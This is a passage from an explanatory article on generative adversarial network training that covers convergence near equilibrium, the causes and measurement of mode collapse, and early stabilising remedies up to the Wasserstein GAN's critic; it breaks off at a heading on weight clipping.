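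The two papers are consistent because Nagarajan and Kolter assumed that every generator close to the equilibrium has the same support as the data. In the Dirac-GAN, even a generator at 0.001 shares no support with data at 0. Nagarajan and Kolter also offered a weaker condition, but Mescheder and colleagues considered it hard to satisfy without already knowing where the data lie. If photographs lie on or near thin surfaces, the Dirac-GAN better describes training on them. Data with a little thickness would damp the circling, but so weakly that training would need very small steps.

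Nagarajan and Kolter instead proposed adding a penalty, η‖∇_ψL‖², to the generator's loss, where η sets the penalty's strength. It steers the generator away from positions that would cause a large change in the discriminator. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is ηθ², which pulls the generator towards the data. They proved that it makes the Wasserstein GAN converge locally too. In a test with eight separate clusters, where ordinary GANs tend to collapse, the generator quickly covered all eight.

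### Does a faster discriminator help?

In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proved convergence by giving the networks separate learning rates. In their theorem, the generator's rate becomes vanishingly small compared with the discriminator's, so the discriminator can stay close to its best response and the generator in effect descends a single loss.

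The theorem assumes that the discriminator has an optimum for each fixed generator and that this optimum moves smoothly as the generator changes. With the logistic loss, the Dirac-GAN's discriminator has no optimum unless θ is 0, because a steeper slope always separates the two points more confidently. The best direction for the slope also flips when θ crosses zero. Mescheder and colleagues trained the Dirac-GAN with separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator and saw no sign of convergence.

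Heusel and colleagues had pointed out that weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, could make their assumption hold. For the Dirac-GAN's discriminator, weight decay is (γ/2)ψ², the same term as the gradient penalty. With this term, the discriminator has an optimum that moves smoothly, and the theorem's reasoning applies. Separate learning rates alone do not remove the rotation.

The theorem also requires smooth gradients, which rules out networks built from the common ReLU units (they output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero). It gives little help in choosing the learning rates, and Heusel and colleagues acknowledged that a faster generator might sometimes work as well. Separate rates improved the results in their image experiments, which is useful evidence for a practical trick but much weaker evidence that the networks had reached an equilibrium.

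### Which methods converge near the equilibrium

Mescheder and colleagues summarised what they and others had established about local convergence. The middle column below covers distributions with densities, and the last column also includes distributions on thin surfaces.

| Method | With densities | In general |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein GAN | No | No |
| WGAN-GP | No | No |
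| DRAGAN (a one-centred penalty near real data) | Yes | No |
| Noise added to the pictures | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimisation | Yes | Yes |
| Roth and colleagues' zero-centred penalty | Yes | Yes |
| R1 or R2 | Yes | Yes |

Consensus optimisation penalises the length of the whole gradient vector field. This penalty can create new resting points that are not equilibria of the game, and Mescheder and colleagues saw this as a problem for deep networks.

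A "no" in the table means that at least one counterexample exists, so the method does not always converge. The negative results for the two Wasserstein methods assume a fixed number of critic updates per generator update, as is usual in practice. Keeping the critic exactly optimal might change the result. The "yes" results also depend on assumptions. For R1 and R2, the generator must be able to reproduce the data exactly, the discriminator must be able to detect any small departure from the data, and the learning rate must be small enough.

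The experiments began with two-dimensional data because there was no reliable way to tell whether training on images had failed to converge. Across four data distributions and six network designs, the R1 and R2 penalties did slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty. On CIFAR-10, training was stable with either R1 or R2 and unstable without a penalty.

The result on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, where GANs had struggled in 2016, was more impressive. Without a penalty, the 2018 network quickly collapsed. With R1, it trained for 500,000 steps and produced convincing, though not fully photorealistic, samples from every category. R1 also let the researchers train a generator of 1024 × 1024 faces at full resolution from the start, whereas earlier work had begun with small pictures and gradually increased the resolution. The networks used other aids, including category labels for ImageNet and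 a running average of the generator's weights, but the ImageNet collapse without a penalty suggests that these aids were not enough by themselves.

WGAN-GP does not converge on the Dirac-GAN but worked well on CIFAR-10, which Mescheder and colleagues called surprising. It may have circled so close to the equilibrium that the pictures were still good. Or a richer discriminator may have stabilized training. If the Dirac-GAN's discriminator can use a curve, ψ₁x² + ψ₂x, it can place its minimum at the data. The generator then moves back whenever it strays, and training can converge without any penalty. The Dirac-GAN therefore proves that circling can happen, but it is not enough to predict which large networks will circle.

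### Far from equilibrium, or without one

Training starts from random weights, usually nowhere near an equilibrium. The theorem about R1 and R2 applies only within some neighbourhood of the solution, whose size nobody knows for a real network, and it doesn't guarantee that training will get there. The developers of R3GAN, a later design, found that training with R1 alone can diverge.

A GAN may have no Nash equilibrium to approach. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, by Farzan Farnia and Asuman Ozdaglar, proves this for some GANs and proposes a different goal. A Nash equilibrium assumes that the players move at the same time, whereas in the theory of GANs the generator moves first and the discriminator responds. In a *proximal equilibrium*, the generator takes into account how the discriminator would respond if it could move only a limited distance. A weight λ sets how heavily that movement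 is penalized. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes the two extremes. When λ is infinite, the discriminator cannot move, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. When λ is zero, the discriminator can respond freely, and the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the standard solution for games in which one player leads. A Stackelberg equilibrium exists under mild conditions.

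In the Dirac-GAN, letting the discriminator respond this way changes the loss from ψθ to ψθ + θ²/(2λ). The extra term has the same form as Nagarajan and Kolter's generator penalty and damps the rotation for the same reason. The generator's update now accounts for the discriminator's response, so the generator tends to overshoot less.

Measurements suggest that real GANs often stop somewhere other than a Nash equilibrium. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard and colleagues, 2019) uses the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian and a measure called the path-angle, which requires less computation. The path-angle is the angle between a straight line from an earlier setting of the weights to the final one and the updates at points along that line. In the unpenalised Dirac-GAN, every update is at right angles to the line leading to the equilibrium.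 Berard and colleagues found substantial rotation in trained GANs, and found that the generator came to rest at a *saddle point* of its own loss, where some directions lead up and others down. *Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training* (2020) reports the same pattern on MNIST, with the discriminator reaching a local minimum and the generator ending at an unstable saddle.

Training can settle at a saddle, even though the generator could improve there by moving alone. A small change to the penalised Dirac-GAN shows how. With γ = 1 and θ²/4 subtracted from the loss, the generator would gain by leaving 0 if the discriminator stayed flat. But the discriminator tilts as soon as the generator moves and pushes it back, so the weights still spiral in to zero. A GAN can therefore train stably without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

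### The Dirac-GAN in 2026

Most modern GANs keep a running average of the generator's weights and use this averaged generator to make the final pictures. In the Dirac-GAN, which researchers still use as a first test for new methods, the averaged generator follows a narrower orbit than the active one, but the active one keeps circling. In *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026) added a loss that pulls the active generator's pictures towards those of the averaged one. They proved that in continuous time any positive weight on this loss makes the Dirac-GAN converge locally.

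They then tested it on full-sized networks using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score introduced by Heusel and colleagues that compares real and generated images in a classifier's feature space, with lower scores being better. On a collection of face photographs, the method improved ProjectedGAN's FID from 3.90 to 3.15 and matched the original's best score after about a third of the training. A version of the score based on an untrained network also fell, from 79.3 to 14.1, so the gain does not seem to come from a quirk of the usual classifier. But the extra loss adds considerable computation to each step, and it slightly worsened the FID of StyleNAT, a GAN built from transformers, from 2.17 to 2.27.

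Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, borrowed from control theory. They treated the weights as a moving body and added a controller with two parts, one that damps the motion and one that mixes each network's gradient into the other's update. In their experiments the Dirac-GAN spiralled in to its equilibrium. They also applied the method to StyleGAN2-ADA, a widely used image generator, and compared FID after seven days of training:

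| Data | Original | Best of nine settings |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.37 | 2.91 |
| Cats, 256 × 256 | 10.48 | 8.18 |
| Faces, 1024 × 1024 | 7.81 | 5.46 |

Most of the other settings also beat the original, and on CIFAR-10 the score fluctuated much less on the last day. The theory is less convincing than the scores. The theorem proves that the weights stop moving, but its underlying equations let them stay at rest anywhere, so stopping does not mean reaching the equilibrium. In the algorithm itself, damping only shortens each network's own gradient step, by at most a tenth in the image experiments. For L = ψθ, the sign of the mixing term then decides whether the weights can spiral inwards, although the theorem allows either sign. Luo and colleagues leave the stability of training in separate steps to future work.

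Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding When to Switch*, changed the training schedule but not the losses. Their program runs a statistical test during training and stops updating the discriminator once there is enough evidence that it can tell real samples from fakes. It then updates the generator until a second test shows that the difference between real and fake samples is small enough. On synthetic data and standard image collections, this method matched or beat the best fixed ratio of discriminator to generator updates. The statistical guarantee limits how often the program switches by mistake, but does not cover whether the weights converge.

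## What is mode collapse, and what causes it?

*Mode collapse* means that the generator produces far less variety than the data contain. It can happen even when a GAN trains smoothly to the end. Goodfellow writes in the tutorial that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, the generated pictures may share a texture or a colour scheme, or show the same dog from several angles. In *mode dropping*, whole groups of data are missing from the output, such as every handwritten four. A generator can also lose nearly all its variety without dropping a group, for example by drawing all ten digits but each in only one handwriting.

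Mode collapse is different from memorising the training data. A generator that memorised every training picture could reproduce their full variety but create nothing new, whereas a collapsed generator may produce only a few thousand different pictures, none of them in the training set. The similar term *model collapse* refers to the loss of variety when developers train a series of models, each on the previous model's output. Researchers now also use "mode collapse" for language models whose answers become too alike after fine-tuning.

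### Two tests with countable modes

Researchers don't know all the modes in a collection of photographs, so they often test GANs on artificial data. One such dataset, the *ring*, consists of eight small round clusters of points, evenly spaced on a circle. In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) used a circle of radius 1 and clusters with a standard deviation of 0.01. They counted a cluster as lost if no generated point fell within three standard deviations of its centre.

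*Stacked MNIST* puts three random digits into the red, green and blue channels of one image, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible combinations. A classifier trained on ordinary digits identifies the digit in each channel, so a program can count the combinations a generator produces. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) drew 25,600 samples from each generator, about 26 for every combination.

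That count can overstate how well a generator covers the data, because a generator that produces some combination at a tenth of the right rate will still produce it at least once in about 92% of such tests. Researchers therefore also report KL(model‖data) over the 1,000 combinations. This divergence is log(1000/k) for a generator that spreads its samples evenly over k combinations, so any score can be converted into an equivalent number of evenly covered modes.

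### Round the ring

When Metz and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN on data arranged in a ring of clusters, the generator put nearly all its points on one cluster at a time. It kept moving from one cluster to another and never spread its points around the ring.

Suppose the real data forms eight equal clusters and all the generated points are on one of them. The best discriminator then outputs 1/9 on that cluster and 1 on the other seven, so the generator can raise its score by moving to any of those seven. Because the generated points are close together, the discriminator's slope is nearly the same for all of them, and they move as a group. The discriminator then lowers its output at the new cluster and raises it at the old one, and the generator moves again. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same after each move.

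Goodfellow explains mode collapse by the order in which the two networks move. The 2014 theory concerns the min-max game, in which the generator moves first. In the max-min game, the discriminator moves first, and the generator's best response is to produce only the image that the discriminator scores highest. Gradient descent on both networks does not clearly favour either order. Goodfellow writes that researchers hope it will behave like min-max, but that it often behaves like max-min.

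In the idealised max-min game, the discriminator does best by committing to an output of ½ everywhere. Every generator then gets the same score, whether it matches the data or draws a single picture, so collapse has no advantage at the solution. But any other fixed discriminator rewards collapse, as in the earlier example with two outcomes, which pushes the generator towards collapse at nearly every step along the way.

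*Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* (Mądry, Aiylam and colleagues, 2018) describes a cleaner test by Jerry Li and colleagues. The data were a mixture of two bell curves on a line. The generator could adjust only two means, and the discriminator consisted of two intervals. When the program computed the best possible discriminator before each generator step, the means always reached the right values. When the generator and discriminator both took ordinary gradient steps, training sometimes succeeded, but more often the two means merged or the gradients vanished. The generator and the data were the same in both cases, so the failures must have come from how the discriminator was updated.

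Metz and colleagues' remedy, *unrolling*, lets the generator's update take the discriminator's response into account. Before each generator step, the program simulates K discriminator updates, which change its weights from ψ to ψ_K. It then differentiates the loss f through all of them:

$$\frac{df}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f(\theta,\psi_K)}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial f(\theta,\psi_K)}{\partial\psi_K}\,\frac{d\psi_K}{d\theta}.$$

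Ordinary training uses only the first term, even if the discriminator gets K real updates for every generator update. The second term measures how a change in the generator would change the discriminator. If moving every point to one cluster would make the discriminator lower its output there, this term discourages the move. The simulated updates affect only the generator's step, and the real discriminator then gets a single normal update.

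With ten unrolling steps, the generator quickly covered the whole ring. Results on Stacked MNIST were more mixed. The last column below gives the KL divergence as an equivalent number of evenly covered modes.

| Discriminator size relative to generator | Unrolling steps | Modes found | KL(model‖data) | Equivalent even modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0 | 31 | 5.99 | 2.5 |
| One quarter | 10 | 327 | 4.66 | 9.5 |
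| One half | 0 | 628 | 2.58 | 76 |
| One half | 10 | 817 | 1.43 | 239 |

With the smaller discriminator, unrolling raised the number of modes more than tenfold, to 327 out of 1,000, but the generator must have produced most of them only rarely. These networks were unusually small. Metz and colleagues found that networks of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 modes without unrolling, which contradicted an earlier paper.

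They then trained ordinary-sized GANs on CIFAR-10 and searched for the noise vector that came closest to reproducing each of a set of training pictures. Generators trained with ten unrolling steps gave the best match for 61% of the pictures, and those trained without unrolling did so for less than 1%. Samples from both looked about equally good. The main drawback of unrolling is that each training step needs more computation, in proportion to the number of simulated updates.

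### Is the divergence to blame?

Many researchers thought that GANs dropped modes because they minimised the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is easy to check on the ring of eight clusters. The table shows several divergences for a generator that spreads its points evenly over some of the clusters and matches their shape exactly. "Non-saturating" is KL(model‖data) − 2 JSD, the divergence that Arjovsky and Bottou derived for the non-saturating loss.

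| Clusters covered | Best discriminator's output there | Jensen-Shannon | KL(model‖data) | Non-saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 2.08 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three divergences fall as the generator covers more clusters, even KL(model‖data), which is the most tolerant of missing modes. Goodfellow used this as evidence against the early belief, since GANs often cover fewer modes than their capacity allows. He also pointed out that GANs trained to minimise an approximation of KL(data‖model), which is infinite if even one mode is missing, still tended to produce only a few modes.

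The divergence can therefore affect what a generator leaves out when it is too small to fit all the data, but it does not explain why a generator that could cover eight clusters stays on one.

### One boundary for every sample

The 2014 convexity proof assumes that probabilities can be adjusted directly, so it doesn't rule out a generator trained on a finite batch getting stuck at a bad solution. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) point out in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* that such a generator has to move its samples instead. On the way to another mode, the samples pass through regions with no data.

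Their smallest example has two real points and two fakes, with an unrestricted discriminator. The table gives the loss under the discriminator's best response, averaged over all four points, so the figures are half the value function. It also includes a *paired* loss, which compares each fake with a real point.

| Position of the fakes | Ordinary loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |
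| One on a real point, one elsewhere | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| One on each real point | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Suppose there are two real points and two fakes. When both fakes are on the same real point, the discriminator outputs 1/3 there and 1 at the other real point. The ordinary loss is then (log ⅓ + 2 log ⅔)/4, or −0.48. To reach the solution, one fake has to move to the other real point, and the loss rises to −0.35 until the fake arrives. The collapsed arrangement is therefore a local minimum. With n real points and n fakes, there are nⁿ − n! such minima, or nearly ten billion when n is ten.

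Sun and colleagues trace mode collapse to the discriminator's single decision boundary. If all the fakes are on one side of it, the generator can improve each one's score by moving it just across, and they may all cross near the same real point. The discriminator then moves the boundary a little, and the generator moves the fakes across it again without bringing them any closer to the rest of the data.

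The paired loss comes from the *relativistic* GANs that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2018. Let a(x) be the discriminator's score for a picture, x₁ to xₙ the real pictures and y₁ to yₙ the fakes. The discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\,a(y_i)-a(x_i)}}.$$

The discriminator's score for each fake is now compared with its score for one particular real picture. If both fakes are on the first real point, the first pair consists of identical points and contributes log ½ whatever the discriminator does. In the second pair, the discriminator can score the real point far above the fake, so the contribution is practically zero and stays there while the second fake moves away. The barrier between collapse and the solution therefore disappears. Sun and colleagues proved that, for any number of points, some path leads from every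 arrangement to the optimum without the loss rising.

However, parts of that path can be completely flat, as in the example, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a training algorithm may not find it. They tested the idea with 100 real points in two clusters, at 0 and 4. The ordinary GAN got stuck near 0 with a discriminator loss of about 0.48, as the theory predicts, and the discriminator's output was close to 1/3 at one cluster and 1 at the other. Both GANs collapsed and eventually escaped, but the paired GAN escaped after 800 iterations, about three times as fast as the ordinary one.

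On CIFAR-10, pairing helped a narrow network much more than an ordinary one. It lowered the FID from 20.13 to 19.31 for the ordinary network, and from 45.20 to 31.26 for one with a quarter as many channels. That fits the theory, because wider networks also escaped collapse faster in the two-cluster test, but FID measures image quality as well as variety. In one comparison on another collection of photographs, pairing made the score slightly worse.

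Pairing does not stop the weights from circling. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) proved that a paired GAN without a gradient penalty does not always converge. With penalties on both real and generated pictures, switching to the paired loss raised the number of modes the generator produced on Stacked MNIST from 693 to all 1,000.

### Can a small set of pictures pass every test?

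Even a GAN that settles at an apparently good solution may lack variety, because a discriminator of limited size cannot detect everything that is missing. Sanjeev Arora and four colleagues proved this in 2017. As Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, restate the result, if the discriminator has p weights, a generator that produces only about

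$$\frac{p\log p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

different images can bring the training objective within ε of its optimum.

In the proof, the generator stores m random images from the data distribution and outputs one of them each time. For any one discriminator, the average output over the stored images is close to the average over all real images, with an error that shrinks like 1/√m. A discriminator with p weights has only about e^(p log p) meaningfully different settings. Once m is large enough, the averages are close for all of those settings at once, so no discriminator of that size can tell the small collection from the full distribution. The stored images need not come from the training set, so this is not necessarily memorisation.

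For a discriminator with a million weights and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about 1.4 billion images (ignoring a constant factor). That many is always enough, though far fewer might do. The figure is tiny compared with the number of possible photographs of faces, but larger than the variety researchers have measured in actual GANs. The theorem doesn't establish whether training ever finds such a generator.

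Some designs add an encoder that turns pictures back into noise vectors, to try to preserve variety. Arora, Risteski and Zhang proved that a similar limit applies to these designs. In their counterexample, a little invisible noise is added to each picture. The encoder extracts that noise, and the generator adds its input noise to one of a limited number of stored pictures. Together they nearly optimize the training objective, even though the encoder's output contains no information about the pictures' content.

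A weak discriminator misses mode collapse, and a powerful one may overfit. In *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, Bai and colleagues (2018) showed that a discriminator designed to distinguish the outputs of one particular family of generators can avoid both problems. In principle, a GAN can then learn the distribution from a manageable number of samples.

### Counting faces with the birthday paradox

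In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly above one half. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the same reasoning to estimate how many different pictures a generator can make. If it produces N pictures with equal probability, the chance of at least one repeat among s samples is approximately

$$1-e^{-s^2/2N}.$$

A generator's output varies continuously, so exact repeats are unlikely. Arora and Zhang therefore used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs in each batch and judged by eye whether any pair showed practically the same picture.

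They trained GANs on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For DCGAN, a batch of 400 faces contained a near-duplicate at least half the time. Setting s to 400 and the probability to one half gives an N of about 115,000, which they rounded up to 400², or 160,000. Batches of 640 contained a near-duplicate about 90% of the time, which gives a roughly similar N of about 89,000. ALI, one of the designs with an encoder, needed batches of 1,000 for an even chance of a near-duplicate, so it could make about a million different faces.

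*Do GANs learn the distribution?*, by Arora, Risteski and Zhang, was published in 2018. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs): What it can generate and What it cannot?* (2018) gives that paper's estimates as 640,000 and one million. The method squares the batch size, so needing 800 faces instead of 400 quadruples the estimate. The estimated variety goes from somewhat less than the training set's to about three times as much, though either figure is far below the number of faces one could photograph.

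On CIFAR-10, Arora and Zhang tested a GAN that took the category as an input. Batches of 50 were enough to find duplicate cars and frogs, which suggests the GAN could produce about 2,500 different pictures of each, while the dataset has 6,000. Finding duplicate aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships took batches of 500. The training pictures closest to the duplicates looked quite different from them, so the generator had lost variety without copying the data.

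The test can also find duplicates because a generator produces one picture far too often. A generator that drew the same face 10% of the time would probably repeat it within 20 samples, even if it could make billions of others. Arora and Zhang argued that this would also be a failure. A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a duplicate. *Estimating the Support Size of GANs for High Energy Physics* calls this the method's strongest limitation. The paper applied the test to a GAN that imitates a particle detector and, for comparison, to data from a conventional simulation. It estimated 400 different events for the GAN and over 4,000 for the simulation.

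Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes. The estimated number of faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off, which is consistent with limited capacity being part of the cause. They called the experiment crude, and a larger discriminator may also improve training in other ways. Metz and colleagues had seen a similar effect on Stacked MNIST, where unrolling helped most when the discriminator was small.

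### What the pictures leave out

A GAN's support size doesn't show what is missing from its output. In 2019, David Bau and colleagues compared generated pictures with real ones, using a network that labels the objects in a scene. A GAN trained on photographs of churches tended to leave out people, cars and fences. The pictures could still look convincing, because a real photograph of a church might have nobody in front of it.

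In a similar study, Shibani Santurkar, Ludwig Schmidt and Mądry used classifiers to label generated faces by attributes such as gender and smiling. ALI produced the categories in fairly even proportions, but several other GANs produced badly skewed ones. The researchers also trained classifiers on generated pictures and found that hundreds of thousands of them were only about as useful as a few hundred real ones. This is strong evidence that the generated pictures lack information present in the real ones, even if one distrusts any particular way of counting duplicates.

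### Judging several pictures together

An ordinary discriminator scores one picture at a time, so it has no direct way to detect that a batch contains the same face 50 times. *Minibatch discrimination*, which Tim Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016, also measures how similar each picture's features are to those of the others in its batch, which makes it easier for the discriminator to reject fakes that are unusually alike. According to Goodfellow, this reduced mode collapse enough that other defects became the most obvious.

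A simpler version gives the discriminator a single number for how much the features vary across the batch. Huang and colleagues report that this increased the number of modes one small GAN produced on Stacked MNIST only from 857 to 881 and hardly improved the KL divergence.

*Packing*, the method in *PacGAN*, needs even less machinery. The discriminator takes m pictures at once, either all real or all generated, and gives them one joint score. Only its input layer has to grow. To see why this helps, suppose the data contain ten digits equally often and compare two faulty generators. One never produces two of the digits and produces the other eight equally often. The other produces all ten, but makes five of them with probability 0.14 each and the rest with probability 0.06. These are the highest accuracies a discriminator can reach when half of its inputs are real:

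| Generator | One digit at a time | Two digits at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits missing | 60% | 68% |
| All ten digits, uneven | 60% | 62% |

The two faults are equally easy to detect from single digits, but missing digits are much easier to detect from pairs, because 36% of real pairs contain at least one of them and no generated pair does. Packing therefore penalises dropped modes more heavily than milder imbalances, and Lin and colleagues proved this more generally. On a grid of 25 clusters, a GAN that judged points in pairs covered every cluster. Lin and colleagues kept the original GAN's other settings unchanged and found that packs of just two or three worked well and added little computation.

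## What remedies were tried, and how do they work?

Researchers were publishing ways to stabilise GANs by 2015, though they had very little theory of why training failed. They found these early remedies by trial and error and justified them loosely. The Wasserstein GAN of 2017 came with a mathematical argument, which later researchers could test separately from the method.

### DCGAN's design rules

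Convolutional networks were the obvious choice for images, but early attempts to scale up GANs with them had failed. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) report that they also had trouble with standard classifier designs. After "extensive model exploration", they settled on five rules.

| Rule | Reason or observation |
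|---|---|
| Replace pooling layers, which shrink a picture by a fixed rule, with convolutions that change its size | The network can learn its own way of resizing |
| Use batch normalisation in both networks | Deep generators wouldn't start learning without it |
| Remove fully connected hidden layers | Averaging the final features instead was more stable but slower, so they chose a compromise |
| Use ReLU units in the generator, with a bounded function (tanh) at the output | The generator learned the range of colours faster |
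| Use "leaky" ReLU units, which keep a small slope for negative inputs, in the discriminator | They worked well, especially at higher resolution |

*Batch normalisation* takes the values a unit produces for all the pictures in a batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4 and 6 become roughly −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Applying it to every layer made the samples oscillate, so Radford and colleagues did not apply it to the generator's last layer or the discriminator's first layer.

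Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) thought batch normalisation helped gradients flow through deep networks, and speculated in an appendix that the noise it adds might help the generator explore. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) suggested that batch normalisation might also help because it makes the discriminator's output for one picture depend on the rest of the batch, which could let it detect that the fakes are all alike. All three explanations may be partly right, but neither group ran an experiment to test them against each other.

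Radford and colleagues also changed the settings of Adam, a version of gradient descent that uses a running average of recent gradients. They lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0002. The running average usually keeps 90% of its old value at each step, but this made training oscillate. Keeping only 50% helped, which makes sense if the weights tend to circle, because older gradients then point in an outdated direction.

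Many researchers adopted the rules, which is good evidence that they helped. However, the paper doesn't report how many runs failed with and without them. Most of its measurements concern the features that the discriminator learned, which a simple classifier could use to label 82.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The closest thing to a direct comparison was a test on MNIST, in which a classifier relied on 50,000 generated digits. Its error rate was 2.98% with digits from DCGAN, 6.28% with digits from a baseline GAN, and 3.1% with real digits.

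*A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) attributes the improved stability to convolutional networks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier failed attempts also used them.

### Tricks from 2016

Salimans and colleagues described their techniques as "heuristically motivated" and hoped that later work would provide convergence guarantees. Besides minibatch discrimination, which is meant to address the loss of variety, they proposed three general remedies.

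*Feature matching* gives the generator a new goal. Let φ(x) be the list of values in one of the discriminator's hidden layers. The generator minimises

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\varphi(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z}[\varphi(G(z))]\big\|^2,$$

so it tries to match the average features of real pictures instead of maximising the discriminator's score. Goodfellow's friends in Montreal had also wanted to match statistics, but from a fixed list, whereas here the discriminator learns which features to compare. Salimans and colleagues wanted to stop the generator from overtraining against the current discriminator. They found that feature matching worked when ordinary training became unstable, but the digits it produced did not look good.

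Feature matching was much more useful for training classifiers with few labels than for generating pictures. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, the error rate was 18.6%, compared with 19.6% for the best earlier method that Salimans and colleagues listed. Minibatch discrimination produced better pictures but worse classifiers, and the researchers wrote that they did not fully understand why.

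*One-sided label smoothing* trains the discriminator to output 0.9 for real pictures instead of 1, while the target for fakes stays at 0. Smoothing was an old technique for classifiers, and recent work had shown that it made them harder to fool. If the targets are α for real pictures and β for fakes, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{data}}(x)+\beta\,p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

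The formula shows why only one target should change. Suppose α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, and a fake moves from a place where p_g is 10,000 times p_data to one where it is 100 times p_data. This is a big improvement, but D rises only from 0.100 to 0.108, and the non-saturating loss falls by less than 0.08. If β is 0, the same move lowers the loss by 4.6. Wiatrak and colleagues describe the technique as keeping the discriminator's outputs between 0.1 and 0.9, which is the two-sided version that Salimans and colleagues rejected.

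*Historical averaging* penalises each network for moving its weights away from their average over all earlier steps. If the weights travel round a circle, their average is near the centre, so the penalty pulls them inwards. In games with only two adjustable numbers, historical averaging found equilibria that ordinary gradient descent kept circling.

Salimans and colleagues tested several techniques on CIFAR-10 by removing them one at a time. They measured the effect with the *Inception score*, which rises when an image classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many categories. The score fell noticeably without label smoothing and much more without minibatch discrimination. Historical averaging helped a GAN trained without labels produce some recognisable objects. These results are better evidence than there was for DCGAN, but they show only that the techniques helped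 in one system.

### The earth-mover distance

Arjovsky and colleagues designed the Wasserstein GAN to avoid the flat Jensen-Shannon divergence. They replaced it with the Wasserstein distance, also known as the *earth-mover distance*. Think of one distribution as piles of earth and the other as the piles one wants. The cost of moving some earth is the amount times the distance, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

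$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\big[\|x-y\|\big].$$

Here γ is a plan that pairs real points x with generated points y, and "inf" means the lowest value that any plan can reach or approach.

Suppose half the real data are at position 0 on a line and half at 4, while the generator puts half its points at 1 and half at 3. The shortest way to match them moves every point by one unit, for an average distance of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Moving the points from 1 to 4 and from 3 to 0 would give an average of 3. If the generator improves to 0.5 and 3.5, the Wasserstein distance falls from 1 to 0.5, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at log 2.

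The distance also reflects wrong proportions. If the generator's points are in the right positions but three quarters of them are at 0, a quarter of all the points have to move four units, so the distance is again 1.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the Wasserstein distance changes continuously with the generator's weights and has a gradient almost everywhere. Neither property holds in general for the Jensen-Shannon or KL divergences.

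### From a transport plan to a critic

Nobody can search through every plan for moving one distribution of photographs onto another. A theorem called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives a second formula for the same distance:

$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g)=\sup_{\|f\|_L\le1}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)].$$

The function f is the critic, which gives each point a score. Training aims to raise the average score of real points as far above that of fakes as possible, but the critic must be *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that the scores of two points can't differ by more than the distance between them. Moving a point by one unit therefore changes its score by at most 1, so the difference in average scores can't exceed the average distance that any transport plan moves the points. The theorem establishes that the best critic's difference equals the smallest average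 distance any plan can achieve.

In the example, one such critic falls from 0 at position 0 to −2 at position 2, then rises back to 0 at position 4. The real points, at 0 and 4, score 0, and the fakes, at 1 and 3, score −1, which gives the correct distance of 1. To raise the fakes' scores, the generator must move the one at 1 to the left and the one at 3 to the right, towards the real points. Without the Lipschitz condition, the critic's scores could all be multiplied by 1,000, which would give a distance of 1,000.

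A Wasserstein GAN's critic is a neural network that outputs an unrestricted score, so the loss has no logarithms. The critic maximises the difference between the average scores of real and fake samples, and the generator maximises the average score of its fakes. If the critic is optimal, its slope gives the generator the true gradient of the Wasserstein distance. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore recommended training the critic as far as possible, which was the opposite of the usual advice for GANs. In practice they used five critic updates for each generator update.

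### Weight clipping and its faults

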